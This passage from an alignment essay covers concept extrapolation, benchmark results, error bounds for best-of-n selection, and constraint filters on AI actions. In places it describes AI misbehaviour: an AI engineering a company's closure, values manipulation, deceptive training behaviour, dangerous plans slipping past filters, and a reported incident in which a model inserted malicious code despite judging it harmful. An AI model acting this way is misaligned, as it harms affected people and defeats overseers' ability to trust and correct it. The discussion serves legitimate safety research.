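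Splintering, as Armstrong and Gorman define it, overlaps with underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues' term for training data that many different functions fit equally well. But underspecified data may leave open a question that any person could answer at once, while people themselves may have no answer when a concept splinters.

### Lions and huskies

Armstrong's standard example is of the first kind. As Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland (2022) describe it in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, every lion in the training photographs is in the desert and every husky is in the snow. A classifier can label every photograph correctly by recognizing either the animal or the background. The labels do not determine what it should call a husky in the desert.

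Armstrong proposes handling this in two steps. The system first generates all the extensions of its training data that it can find, which in this case should include an animal classifier and a background classifier. It then chooses among them, for example by asking a person about one husky in the desert. The person's answer labels that picture and also determines which classifier the system uses from then on.

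The system needs new pictures to find the candidates, but it doesn't need labels for them. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee et al.) describes one such method, DivDis, which trains several classifiers that all fit the labelled data but make different predictions on the new inputs, then uses a few extra labels to pick one. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) presents an alternative that makes the classifiers disagree on only some of the new inputs.

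Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that two classifiers give to "husky" for an unlabelled picture. The probability that the first outputs "lion" and the second "husky" is (1 − p₁)p₂, and the probability of the reverse is p₁(1 − p₂). If p₁ is 0.4 and p₂ is 0.7, these are 0.42 and 0.12. If 0.42 is among the highest values in the batch, ACE trains the first classifier to output "lion" for this picture and the second to output "husky". It doesn't train them to disagree on pictures where they probably agree. A small accidental difference between them can thus grow into the difference between recognizing animals and recognizing backgrounds.

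### Benchmark results

How many pictures the classifiers should disagree on depends on the mix rate, the share of new inputs where the candidate concepts give different answers. Daniels and colleagues compared methods on six collections of images or text at mix rates from 10 to 100 per cent. ACE takes a minimum mix rate as a setting. Set to 10 per cent, it was the best method when the true rate was 10 per cent, but its accuracy fell as the true rate rose. Set to 50 per cent, it was best at true rates of 50 per cent and above and did poorly below that. DivDis did best at 50 per cent, and a third method, D-BAT, at 100 per cent.

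So each method works best under a particular assumption about how often the concepts disagree. ACE at least makes that assumption explicit, and it comes with a proposed way to estimate the rate without labels. The evaluation used the correct test labels to match each classifier to a concept, so these results show how well the methods find the right candidate, not how well anyone could choose it.

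*Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* describes a test with faces that Aligned AI had released earlier. In the labelled pictures, smiling faces have the word "HAPPY" written on them and the others have "SAD". In some of the unlabelled pictures, the word and the expression conflict. The task is to produce one classifier for expressions and one for words. The company's method scored 0.925 when 10 per cent of the unlabelled pictures were in conflict, and averaged 0.903 over rates of conflict from 0 to 30 per cent. Mostly random behaviour can reach 0.75, so these scores are less impressive than they look. Two classifiers that both classify by the word would also average 0.75, with 100 per cent on words and 50 per cent on expressions. One commenter objected that the task is really about clustering. A program could sort the unlabelled pictures into four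 groups, use the labels to identify two of them, and then build both classifiers from the groups.

The company also tried ACE on CoinRun, the platform game in which agents learned to run right instead of fetching the coin. According to *Alignment can improve generalisation through more robustly doing what a human wants*, ACE explored levels with moved coins, without receiving rewards, and separated the two possible goals. A person then chose which of two pictures deserved a high reward. With that single answer, the agent's margin over a baseline that moved and jumped right at random was more than four times an ordinary agent's. A cautious version that pursued both goals without human input doubled the ordinary agent's margin.

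These are good results for repairing a wrong concept, but two candidates were enough in each case. Armstrong described a simpler task to Filan that shows why this is unusual. Each picture contains two zeros or two ones, one above the other. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but each curve of each zero could also distinguish the pictures. The new pictures determine which features are worth separating. If some have a zero above a one, the system can learn to separate the upper digit from the lower, but if they mix the left and right halves of digits, it will learn different features. The system doesn't separate features that always occur together in the new data, so it might still have no separate candidates for the first molecular smiley it encounters.

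Looking for more candidates may not help much either. *Unraveling the key components of OOD generalization via diversification* found that increasing the number of classifiers did not solve the practical problems of these methods. The best learning algorithm depended on the unlabelled data, and using the second-best one could lower accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. Larsen had a more basic doubt about the plan. Even if a system generates the correct extension of human goals, he didn't see how that would get those goals into a deep learning system.

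### Choosing when nobody knows the answer

In all these tests the labels are ambiguous, but a person can resolve the ambiguity with one answer. A husky in the desert is still a husky, and the programmers know whether the coin was the goal. We therefore learn little from these tests about the second step when the person does not know the answer either.

Stuart Armstrong invented a case in which most people would hesitate. An AI runs a company and has learned to increase the value of its shares. It starts making semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue, and gives prototypes to the shareholders. The government bans further production and the company closes, as the AI had planned. The shareholders now own the only such bears, which bring them prestige and are excellent companions.

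We could estimate whether the bears are worth more to the shareholders than the lost shares. It is harder to say whether making them was right. Armstrong says he could decide either way, depending on the details, and that a person's verdict may depend on which analogies come to mind first. Someone who thinks of pets may be more tolerant than someone who thinks of servants. Even so, he points out that people rarely conclude that the AI should have hacked the stock ticker instead, so some answers are still ruled out.

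If asking does not help, the system could compromise between the candidates. Armstrong has suggested maximizing the sum of their logarithms. Suppose an AI trained on videos of happy people has two candidate goals, R₁, the number of happy people, and R₂, the number of such videos. Its budget would pay for 1,000 people, for a million videos, or for a mixture. If it maximizes R₁ + R₂, it makes only videos, because they are cheaper. If t is the share of the budget that it spends on people, the logarithmic rule instead maximizes

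log(1,000t) + log(1,000,000(1 − t))

which is largest at t = ½, so it pays for 500 people and 500,000 videos.

Half of the budget is wasted in this example, since nobody wanted the videos. The compromise is more attractive if the candidates are pleasure and satisfied preference and people have no settled view. But the result depends on which candidates are in the set. If the first step adds a worthless third candidate that also needs its own share of the budget, each gets a third, so someone still has to decide which extensions should be included.

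### Extending concepts as philosophy

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith argues that people already have a practice for such decisions. Philosophers propose an analysis of a concept, such as "knowledge is justified true belief", and test it on unusual cases. If the analysis conflicts with their intuitions, they may revise either one, and they also care about how simple and appealing the principles are. They hope to reach reflective equilibrium, where their principles and intuitions fit together as well as possible. The familiar cases correspond to training data, and the unusual ones to off-distribution inputs.

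Carlsmith doubts that this process always leads to one objectively correct result. His example is whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. People start with different values, and even one set of values may support different verdicts, depending on how someone refines the concepts involved. People may still want an AI to extend their concepts the way they do, simply because that way is theirs. They may be unable to describe it, and it may differ between groups. Teaching it to an AI might therefore be more like bringing someone up in a culture than like teaching mathematics.

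He also thinks that we can't always separate a starting concept from the method of extending it. If two philosophers agree on ordinary cases of knowledge but disagree about a strange one, they may have started with different concepts, or they may have refined the same concept differently. Sometimes nothing determines which description is correct. This is a problem for distinguishing the two failures, because a wrongly learned concept sounds like a bad starting concept and bad extrapolation sounds like a bad method of extending one.

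The same is true of a trained scorer. Its weights come from the examples and the inductive bias together, and they do not store a concept separately from a method for extending it. Weight decay drove the first two weights of the small linear scorer towards equality, and we can accurately describe this either as teaching the scorer a rival concept or as extending the training examples in a particular way.

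But the definitions in this case depend on whether a stable rival concept predicts the scores, not on that separation. Engineers can check this by retraining the scorer and testing it on new inputs. Carlsmith's point affects how we describe some errors more than how we detect or repair them.

### What remains of the two failures

Unsettled cases are a bigger problem for the definitions, because without a correct score there is no error to classify. One way to repair them is to replace the single concept c with a set C of all the extensions that people would find acceptable. An input is settled if every member of C gives it the same score, and only then can the scorer's answer be plainly right or wrong. (Some philosophers treat vague words in a similar way, under the name supervaluationism.)

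Suppose x₁ in the small scorer stands for pleasure and x₂ for satisfied preference, and the designers wanted happiness but never decided which of the two they meant. C then contains both x₁ and x₂. On the input (0, 1, 0), a satisfied preference without pleasure, x₁ gives 0 and x₂ gives 1. Runs A and B both gave 0.5, which was a wrong-concept failure when the intended concept was x₁ but is now neither right nor wrong. On (0, 0, 10), x₁ and x₂ both give 0, so the two runs' scores of 3 and −4 are still wrong.

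A scorer can learn the wrong concept of happiness even if people haven't settled what happiness is. If it has learned the shape of a smile, it will call a miserable person with a polite smile happy, which is wrong whether happiness is pleasure or satisfied preference. So the distinction between bad extrapolation and wrong learning still applies, except to inputs where the human concept gives no verdict.

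Stability can matter even for the inputs that drop out. Depending on the starting values of the first two weights, the score for (0, 1, 0) can end up at 0.1 in one run and 0.9 in another. Each score is close to an acceptable extension. But a hospital that retrained such a scorer every year might treat the same kind of patient differently each time, for no reason it could give the patient.

Carlsmith adds that many unsettled cases matter less than familiar ones. Someone who values life may not know whether a self-replicating pattern in a computer simulation is alive, but the features that make the pattern a borderline case may also make it less valuable. This is often plausible, but not always, and his main exception is manipulation. A highly capable AI could influence people in ways that our concept of manipulation does not clearly cover, and extending the concept badly could do permanent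 damage.

### Human values as their own standard

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, thinks people's values may have the same weakness as learned scorers. He thinks they probably make sense only in a small region of possible situations and produce more or less random judgments elsewhere. An AI that sincerely tried to help might put people in situations to which their values no longer apply, or invent options far more addictive than video games. In searching for what people like most, it would in effect be searching for adversarial examples against them.

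One reader asked how people's values could be mistaken if those values are the standard. An image classifier makes a mistake when its answer differs from people's, but people's values would have nothing to differ from. Even if someone's values ranked two alien situations at random, that ranking would be correct by those values.

Dai's first answer was that some values seem less arbitrary than others. A value that someone learned in childhood, or can support with deep philosophical reasons, is more plausibly their own than one caused by a cosmic ray hitting their brain. He thinks values produced by random extrapolation are more like the one caused by the cosmic ray. This intuition is hard to dismiss, but a reader could reply that every basic value is arbitrary in the sense that nothing further justifies it.

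His second answer, which avoids this difficulty, is that people apply their values to their mental picture of the world rather than directly to the physical world, and that picture can be wrong. He suggests that many ineffective charities succeed because they mislead the part of the mind that judges how much a gift helps others. Donors who want to help but give to a useless charity are mistaken by their own standard. If a situation is so alien that people can't form any picture of it, they may have no verdict that could be wrong. The reader had similarly said that he expected to be indifferent between two completely alien situations.

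Another commenter pointed out that people can check their quick reactions by explicit reasoning. The standard can therefore be the judgment they would reach with accurate information and enough time, rather than whatever they say at a given moment. An adversarial example is then a case where the immediate judgment differs from the considered one. If there is no considered judgment, the case is unsettled.

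A third participant objected that there is either nothing to worry about or nothing to be done. If people can recognize the cases in which their values misfire, their full set of values already accounts for those cases, and if they can't, no one will ever correct the error. But people can miss an error at first and recognize it later, when the harm is done. Gamblers, for example, may not recognize their mistake in the casino on Saturday but see it clearly on Monday, after they have lost the money.

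Dai doubts that reasoning is a reliable safeguard. Quick reactions and explicit reasoning can be wrong in the same direction, and he expects that some wrong arguments are extremely persuasive. He also thinks values are easier to attack than to defend, because an AI that wants to change someone's values can easily check whether it has succeeded, while an AI that wants to protect them has to tell manipulation apart from useful discussion. If an AI can influence how people reflect, their considered judgment is no longer an independent standard.

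### Disagreement after reflection

These replies suggest a test for inputs on which people doubt the scorer's answer. Engineers would describe the case fully to a varied group of people, give them time to think and hear arguments, and ask for their verdicts. If nearly everyone agrees on an answer and the scorer gives a different one, the scorer has failed. Retraining it or changing one attribute of the input at a time can help show how. If people remain divided or keep changing their minds, the human concept may not settle the case.

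A single vote is not enough to tell why people are divided. Suppose 100 people judge the teddy bears and 50 approve. The engineers could ask the same people again a month later, starting with a different analogy. If 95 repeat their earlier answers, most have a settled concept, but not the same one, and the designers must decide whose concept the scorer should follow. If only about half repeat their answers, few have a settled view. Ordinary preference data would hide this difference, because the Bradley–Terry formula turns an even split into equal scores whether raters disagree firmly, answer at random or think the two options are equally good.

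People may keep disagreeing about a question that has a correct answer. They may have different beliefs about whether the bears suffer, for example, which better information could settle. If moral questions have objective answers, half of the group may also be wrong, as they could be about a hard problem in mathematics. Agreement doesn't prove that an answer is correct either, since everyone may share the same prejudice. A careful panel of free men in ancient Athens might well have agreed that slavery was acceptable.

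The test also depends on what counts as reflection. Nobody has said how long it should last, which arguments people should hear, or in what order. If the order changes the result, the engineers can report that the case is unsettled under their procedure, but another procedure might have produced agreement. People would also need help to understand descriptions of many of the outcomes that a very capable system would consider. That help would probably have to come from an AI, whose choice of words and comparisons could then decide the verdict.

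## Which failure matters more for value learning

In value learning, a system learns from data what people value, instead of having programmers write it down. The system then uses what it has learned to score options and choose among them. A chatbot might pick one answer out of sixteen, and a more capable system might pick one plan out of millions. The harm a flawed scorer does depends on both the flaw and how widely the system searches for high scores.

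### Picking the best of n answers

In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. Let p(y) be the probability that the language model writes the answer y in a single attempt. The procedure can return y only if y turns up in at least one of the n attempts, and the probability of that is at most n times p(y):

P(the procedure returns y) ≤ n · p(y)

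So selection makes no answer more than n times likelier than it was. If e(y) is the size of the scorer's error on y, the average error can grow at most n-fold too:

Σ P(returns y) · e(y) ≤ n · Σ p(y) · e(y)

If scores run from 0 to 1 and the average error is 0.001, the average error on the selected answers is at most 0.016 for n = 16. For n = 10,000 the limit is 10, which is useless because no error on this scale can exceed 1.

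The same reasoning limits the harm from the errors. The answer the scorer picks can be worse than the one a perfect judge would have picked from the same sixteen by at most the sum of the scorer's errors on those two answers. Each of these errors averages at most 0.016, so the average loss is at most 0.032.

A scorer can come close to the worst case. If one answer in 1,000 is worthless but gets the top score, and all other scores are correct, the average error is 0.001. Best-of-16 then returns a worthless answer about 1.6 per cent of the time, and best-of-10,000 almost always does. If the scorer instead underrated some good answers, selection would make errors rarer among the returned answers.

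Researchers often measure how far selection has moved a model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here is the average logarithm of how much more likely the returned answers have become. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this divergence is at most log(n) − (n − 1)/n. This bound grows slowly, from about 1.8 for n = 16 to 8.2 for n = 10,000. But a model can fail completely even when the divergence is small. If worthless answers were originally one in 1,000, a model that wrote nothing else would have a divergence of only log(1,000), or about 6.9.

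The limit is the same whether the scorer learned a stable rival concept or gives arbitrary scores, because the derivation uses only the average size of the errors. It assumes that engineers measured that average on answers from the same language model to the same kinds of prompt. If users start asking about something new, the figure of 0.001 may no longer hold. However large n is, sampling can't produce an answer that the language model never writes, which protects against the equivalent of molecular smileys.

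### Low average error with a large loss

If a planner chooses from a fixed set of options, and a fixed training distribution covers all of them, a low enough average error guarantees a good choice. Suppose the scorer's average error on that distribution is ε and every option has a probability of at least q. The error on any single option is then at most ε/q, since a larger error would by itself push the average above ε. The planner's choice is therefore at most 2ε/q worse than the best option. With q = 0.0001, an average error of 0.000005 keeps this loss to at most 0.1. A planner that can construct any option does not have this guarantee.

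The guarantee disappears if we set the error bound ε before the training distribution is chosen. However small ε is, some training distributions give a worthless option a probability below ε. A scorer could give that option a score of 1 and score everything else correctly. Its average error would still be below ε, but the planner would choose the worthless option. With 2^65536 possible black-and-white images, at least one has a probability of 2^−65536 or less, so no feasible test could show that the error is low enough.

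Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. If they maximize the average score minus λ times the KL divergence, the trained model ideally writes each answer y with a probability proportional to

p(y) · exp(f(y)/λ)

where f(y) is its score. With scores from 0 to 1, no answer becomes more than e^(1/λ) times likelier. For λ = 0.36 that factor is about 16, as in best-of-16. For λ = 0.1 it is already about 22,000. The penalty thus gives the same kind of guarantee as best-of-n sampling, and a developer who weakens it to get higher scores loses the guarantee quickly.

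### A search with the three-weight scorer

The small linear scorer lets us compare the two failures when a search can reach every input of a given length. The intended concept was the first number, happiness, but training left the first two weights at 0.5 each and never changed the third. To make the arbitrary part more realistic in size, suppose there are 100 untrained features instead of one, each with a weight of 0.3 or −0.3.

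The highest-scoring input points in the same direction as the weights. Its happiness, as a fraction of the maximum possible for an input of that length, is therefore the first weight divided by the length of the weight vector.

| Fault | Calculation | Share of the attainable true value |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong concept only: weights 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 / √0.5 | 71% |
| Arbitrary weights only: first weight 1, plus 100 weights of size 0.3 | 1 / √(1 + 9) | 32% |
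| Both faults | 0.5 / √(0.5 + 9) | 16% |

Which failure does more damage depends on the number of untrained features and the weights learned in training. With only 11 untrained features, the arbitrary weights alone would leave about 71 per cent of the attainable happiness, the same as the wrong concept alone, and with fewer features the wrong concept would do more damage. A wrong concept can also be worse than an even split. If training had ended with weights of 0.1 on happiness and 0.9 on the curve of the mouth, the search would get 11 per cent of the attainable happiness even with no untrained features.

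The outcome also depends on the trade-offs the search faces. With the fixed length in this example, weights of 0.49 on happiness and 0.51 on curved mouths would still give 69 per cent of the maximum happiness, which is hardly a catastrophe. But if the planner instead has a fixed amount of resources, and a unit of happiness takes as much to produce as a unit of curved mouth, it puts everything into mouths, because each unit adds 0.51 to the score instead of 0.49. It then produces no happiness.

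### Change without search

It seems plausible that a strong search for high scores exposes both failures, while a change in the world without such a search exposes wrong concepts. The linear scorer partly supports this. If polite smiling becomes fashionable and the curve of everyone's mouth rises by 1, every retrained copy overrates everyone by 0.5. The untrained weights make no difference because nobody's photograph has gained any of the untrained features.

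But the world can also introduce new features. The eye-disease classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues trained behaved differently from one another on images from a new type of camera, though no program had searched for images that would make them differ.

Search still makes a larger difference to arbitrary errors, because it can make them add up. If all 100 untrained features change by 1, the typical error is 0.3 × √100 = 3 when the directions are random and 30 when a search chooses them. The error about smiles can arise without a search because it comes from a single feature that ordinary changes in fashion can alter. The first half of the claim is therefore a tendency, which fails when a change in the world involves one untrained feature with a large weight.

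The second half also needs qualifying, because a strong search can hide a wrong concept. When the scorer has both faults, the untrained features make up 95 per cent of the optimum's squared length. An engineer who looked at the optimum would see something like noise and learn nothing about polite smiles. If she then removed the arbitrary weights, the optimum would look right, as it did after adversarial training, and she might well stop checking.

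### Is every departure fatal?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that machine learning will not produce values safe enough for a superintelligence. Joe Carlsmith reconstructs their argument in an essay on how human-like an AI's motivations have to be. In his account, training leaves an AI with a tangle of strange drives that happen to earn high ratings, and a far more capable AI acting on the same drives would create a world that is worthless to people. He sees an older idea behind this argument, that extreme optimization turns even a slight error in values into a catastrophe.

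In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky plays down his earlier picture of an AI that has most human values but lacks one or two. He now thinks current methods are too crude to get that close. He expects some terms to come out roughly right on the training distribution, but with a maximum elsewhere that is far from what the designers hoped for. Either failure could lead to this, because a rival concept has its own maximum, and so does a function whose values are arbitrary off the training distribution.

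Carlsmith accepts the conclusion for an AI that pursues long-term outcomes extremely hard. But he notes that the usual theoretical arguments would also apply to people. They imply that if two people with slightly different values each optimized the future without limit, each would find the other's world nearly worthless. Many readers will find that hard to believe. Carlsmith himself offers the reply that AIs differ from people much more than people differ from each other.

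In the budget example, a planner with a score of 0.49x₁ + 0.51x₂ gives up happiness completely. If the score has diminishing returns, say 0.49 log x₁ + 0.51 log x₂, the planner spends 49 per cent of the budget on happiness, so a small error in the weights causes only a small error in the outcome. Diminishing returns would not help if the AI left happiness out altogether, or if its score for molecules had no upper limit. Still, "any departure is fatal" is too strong as a general statement about optimization, because it depends on assumptions about how the valued things trade off and which of them the learned score includes.

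### Whether training can remove the errors

If enough training removed the errors that searches find, engineers would have less reason to care which failure had caused them. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed in 2018 about whether it would. Christiano based his hopes for adversarial training on a guess that a network must be larger to handle every slight alteration of natural images correctly than to handle most of them. On that view, the errors are a sign that a network has too little capacity and data.

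Zack Davis, who reviewed the exchange six years later in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, reports that robust classifiers generally need larger networks, as Christiano guessed. He also cites a caveat from Madry and colleagues, whose robust digit classifier remained vulnerable to attacks that use second derivatives or no gradients.

Go provides evidence on the other side. The rules settle who has won, so trainers can label any finished game correctly without asking anyone. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organization FAR.AI, describes an attack on the Go program KataGo. The attackers trained an opponent with less than 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won 97 per cent of games against a version that plays better than any human. Letting KataGo look further ahead made it harder to exploit, but the attack still worked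 when the program examined up to 10 million positions. The same exploit transferred to two other Go programs, which suggests a shared weakness more than an accident of one network.

Correct labels and superhuman play were therefore not enough. But KataGo had learned mainly by playing against itself, while Christiano's prediction was about training against an adversary. The FAR.AI essay cites a closer test of that prediction from 2022, in which Ziegler and colleagues could still exploit language models after extensive adversarial training. Neither result shows how much larger networks would behave. In early 2023 the essay gave what it called subjective estimates: a 20 per cent chance that the problem would be solved before AI transforms society, and a 35 per cent chance that it would never be solved.

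Larger networks may also help by changing the inductive bias. In the comments on Davis's essay, one reader pointed to a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters. When the shape and texture of an image suggest different objects, it goes by shape 87 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for people, and no earlier model had come so close. A rival concept based on texture would then be less of a danger. Wei Dai replied that researchers had been trying to correct this bias while they scaled up their networks, so size might not explain the improvement. He also asked whether the larger networks resemble people on unfamiliar inputs, where agreement matters most for value learning. The other reader didn't expect either people's visual systems or networks to do very well on such inputs, and thought that people cope by experimenting and talking to each other.

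Another reader doubted that all the categories people care about have boundaries that a scorer could learn. A small change to a business plan can alter what the business does and turn a profit into a loss. He compared this with Newton's method for finding the roots of an equation, where a tiny change in the starting point can lead to a different root, and the borders between the regions that lead to each root are infinitely intricate. At most points this doesn't matter, but a search can pick a point where it does. If he is right, any scorer that rates plans by their results would still make some errors about what a plan leads to, even if its concept of a good result were perfect.

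### Where the labels would come from

Wei Dai has a more basic objection to relying on adversarial training for values. The training needs correct labels, and nobody has them for futures unlike any labelled example. He also suspects that this training fixes particular weaknesses but not their causes.

The lack of labels is a much bigger problem for bad extrapolation than for a wrongly learned concept. Labels on ordinary cases can often correct the wrong concept. Anyone can say that a miserable person with a polite smile is not happy, and a few such examples may remove the error everywhere. Correcting bad extrapolation requires labels on the strange cases where the scores are arbitrary, and people may misjudge those cases or have no settled view of them.

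Dai proposes working out how good philosophical reasoning operates, a subject he calls metaphilosophy, and using the answer to extend human values to new situations. A commenter objected that this looks circular, because anyone who asks what good reasoning is already relies on some idea of a good answer. But people have improved their standards of reasoning in mathematics and science from within, so the circularity doesn't necessarily defeat the proposal. Nobody yet has a metaphilosophy that engineers could use. In the meantime, they can try to keep the system from making molecular smileys, a more modest goal that doesn't require knowing how good a molecular smiley is.

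### Honesty and schmonesty

In reply to the argument from extreme optimization, Carlsmith says that engineers do not have to build an AI that maximizes its values over the long-term future. They can aim for one that follows instructions and rejects certain kinds of action, such as deceiving its operators or resisting shutdown. He asks us to compare an AI that avoids dishonest actions with one that avoids actions that fail a slightly different standard, "schmonesty". The two standards gave the same results throughout training and testing but differ in some other cases.

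Schmonesty is a stable rival concept, so this is a wrong-concept failure. Carlsmith thinks the second AI may be safe anyway. Its concept only has to rule out the dangerous actions the AI has a chance to take, and may do so even if it differs from honesty in some bizarre hypothetical. Two people, Bob and Sally, may also apply "honest" differently to far-fetched cases, and someone who trusts Sally in an unusual situation need not expect Bob to lie in it.

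The crucial difference is between using a learned concept to classify and maximizing it. A scorer can reliably recognize unfamiliar photographs of cats even though the image with its highest cat score looks nothing like a cat, as in the dispute about generated faces. Carlsmith suggests that an honest person makes sure her action is honest enough and then chooses on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest action. An AI doing the same picks the action a with the highest usefulness g(a) among those with h(a) ≥ τ, where h(a) is the honesty score it gives the action and τ is a threshold. This search selects for higher g but does not select for h beyond τ.

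An AI can still find dangerous plans that the filter wrongly passes. Suppose it considers 10,000 plans for making money, one plan in 100 is dangerous, and the filter passes one dangerous plan in 1,000. The chance that any dangerous plan gets through is then about 10 per cent. With a million plans, about ten get through, and if dangerous plans tend to be the most profitable, the AI will probably choose one of them. Carlsmith calls this the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem and treats it as one of the two biggest for his approach. The other is giving the constraint the right weight. An AI that gives honesty too little weight will lie when enough is at stake, and one that gives it too much may be too cautious to be useful.

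If the filter's misses are arbitrary, a second filter trained separately will miss different plans. Two independent filters that each pass one dangerous plan in 1,000 would together pass one in a million, so out of 10,000 dangerous plans, the expected number that get through falls from ten to 0.01. If both filters have instead learned schmonesty, and schmonesty allows statements that are literally true but misleading, the second filter adds almost nothing, because every plan that depends on such statements passes both. But engineers who discover this gap can describe it in a sentence and train against it.

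Carlsmith adds that even an AI that maximized schmonesty would not obviously try to seize power. An AI with nearly any long-term goal has a reason to want power, because power helps to achieve the goal, but an AI that chooses the most schmonest action available now has no such reason by default. He says he has not found an argument that rules like honesty are as fragile as long-term goals, and would like to see one.

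Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would constantly be in situations unlike its training because it is more intelligent and has more options. Even a filter would then face a stream of unfamiliar cases. Carlsmith answers that developers could raise an AI's capabilities only while it has no dangerous options, then train and test it again at the new level before giving it any. That would remove one source of unfamiliar inputs, but the AI's first real opportunity to do something terrible will still differ from all the tests, because none of them were real.

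The evidence so far partly supports Carlsmith. Current chatbots mostly follow instructions on inputs that their developers did not foresee, and he complains that pessimists count the failures as evidence but not the successes. However, few chatbots have had to turn down an option that would have given them much power, which weakens this evidence. Carlsmith limits his optimism to AIs of intermediate ability. He thinks relying on the strange drives of a superintelligence would be extremely dangerous, and hopes that earlier AIs will help people find another way.

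### Comparing the remedies

Engineers can reduce the harm in four main ways: training on more varied data, limiting the search, having the system act on its own uncertainty, and asking people. The linear scorer with both faults shows how much each can achieve. Its search starts from 16 per cent of the attainable happiness.

| Remedy | Effect on the scorer or the search | Share of the attainable true value |
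|---|---|---|
| None | | 16% |
| Add one labelled example of happiness without a curved mouth | The first two weights become 1 and 0 | 32% |
| Average 100 copies whose untrained weights have random signs | The untrained weights shrink from 0.3 to about 0.03 | 65% |
| Allow untrained features at most a tenth of the input's length | The search stays close to the training data | 70% |
| Subtract a large penalty for disagreement between copies | The search avoids untrained features | 71% |
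| Combine the labelled example with the average | Both faults are small | 96% |

Averaging, limiting the search and penalizing disagreement all stop at or just below 71 per cent, the highest share possible while the concept is still wrong. The labelled example corrects the concept, but used alone it raises the share by only 16 points, because the untrained features still dominate the search. After averaging, it raises the share by 31 points. An engineer who tried the labelled example first might wrongly conclude that the concept was not the problem.

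More varied data works well against a rival that somebody has thought of. It works less well against arbitrary scores, because each new example corrects only the features it contains. With 100 untrained features, the trainers would need examples that cover all 100, and nobody can list all the untrained features of a real image or plan.

Developers can limit search without labels by drawing fewer samples, keeping a stronger penalty for departing from the original model, or training in a way that doesn't reward high scores at all. The FAR.AI essay compares training schemes by how much incentive they give one system to exploit another. Reinforcement learning against a reward model gives a strong incentive, because exploiting the reward model is part of what the training rewards. Imitating human demonstrations gives hardly any, but according to the essay it would probably reach only about human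 ability.

A proposal called iterated distillation and amplification is in between. Copies of an imitation-trained model answer parts of a hard question for each other. The copies have a reason to avoid sub-questions likely to produce errors, though one bad answer could still spread to all the others. The essay favors methods that remain safe when some learned parts fail, because efforts to make those parts robust had progressed slowly.

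A planner can also build on methods that have worked before, as people do when planning a holiday, instead of ranking every conceivable option by how good it sounds. An AI that knew its scores were unreliable for unusual plans might avoid them. But it would have to recognize which plans it was scoring unreliably, and its designers might see an exploit in a plan it considers brilliant.

Acting on uncertainty is one way to recognize these failures. Copies with different arbitrary weights disagree about molecules, so the system can avoid molecules or ask about them. A stable wrong concept produces no such disagreement unless engineers create it on purpose, as ACE and DivDis do. Even then, if the candidates do not include the intended concept, a person's answer will only identify the least bad one.

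Asking people directly takes little effort for cases like polite smiles, but their answers are unreliable for the strangest cases. Asking also has to keep up with the system being trained, which, the FAR.AI essay warns, may find new exploits of a reward model faster than people can correct them, or may learn to deceive people instead. Engineers can use diagnostic tests, such as retraining and changing one attribute at a time, to find where a human answer would be most useful.

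For a system that searches little, such as a chatbot choosing among sixteen answers, a wrongly learned concept is probably the more serious failure. It causes errors on ordinary inputs, and averaging does not reduce these errors, nor does comparing retrained copies reveal them. For a system that can search far outside its training data, the arbitrary scores of a badly extrapolated concept may well do more damage at first, because there are so many untrained directions. Unlike a wrong concept, this is a failure engineers can limit without knowing the right answers. Once they have limited it, the wrong concept determines how good the result can be.

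### Having the concept and not acting on it

A system may also have learned the intended concept but choose its actions by some other criterion. Hibbard's critics allowed for this when they granted that a superintelligence could predict what people would call a smile. In the linear example, one part of a system might estimate x₁ perfectly and use it to answer questions, while another part chose actions by 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂. Giving the first part more labels would not change the system's actions. Carlsmith makes the same distinction when he writes that an AI can understand what "honesty" means without being motivated by it, though he thinks that learning human concepts early in training makes them more likely to shape an AI's motives.

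Yudkowsky raised a darker version in the 2018 exchange. He argued that an optimization process powerful enough to reproduce human judgments in fine detail might not be neutral in the way gradient descent is. It could give the right labels in training because doing so served some aim of its own. Neither more varied data nor a larger network would then reveal the problem, since the labels would already be correct.

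A system can also recognize that an action is harmful and still take it, without any hidden plan. The UK AI Security Institute, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), describes a cybersecurity test in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real software project. In simulated replays, the model often attacked even where it answered, when asked directly, that this would harm real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, suggest that its safety training may have generalized less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. If so, the part of the model that chooses actions extrapolated badly, and engineers who had tested only its answers to direct questions would have found nothing wrong.
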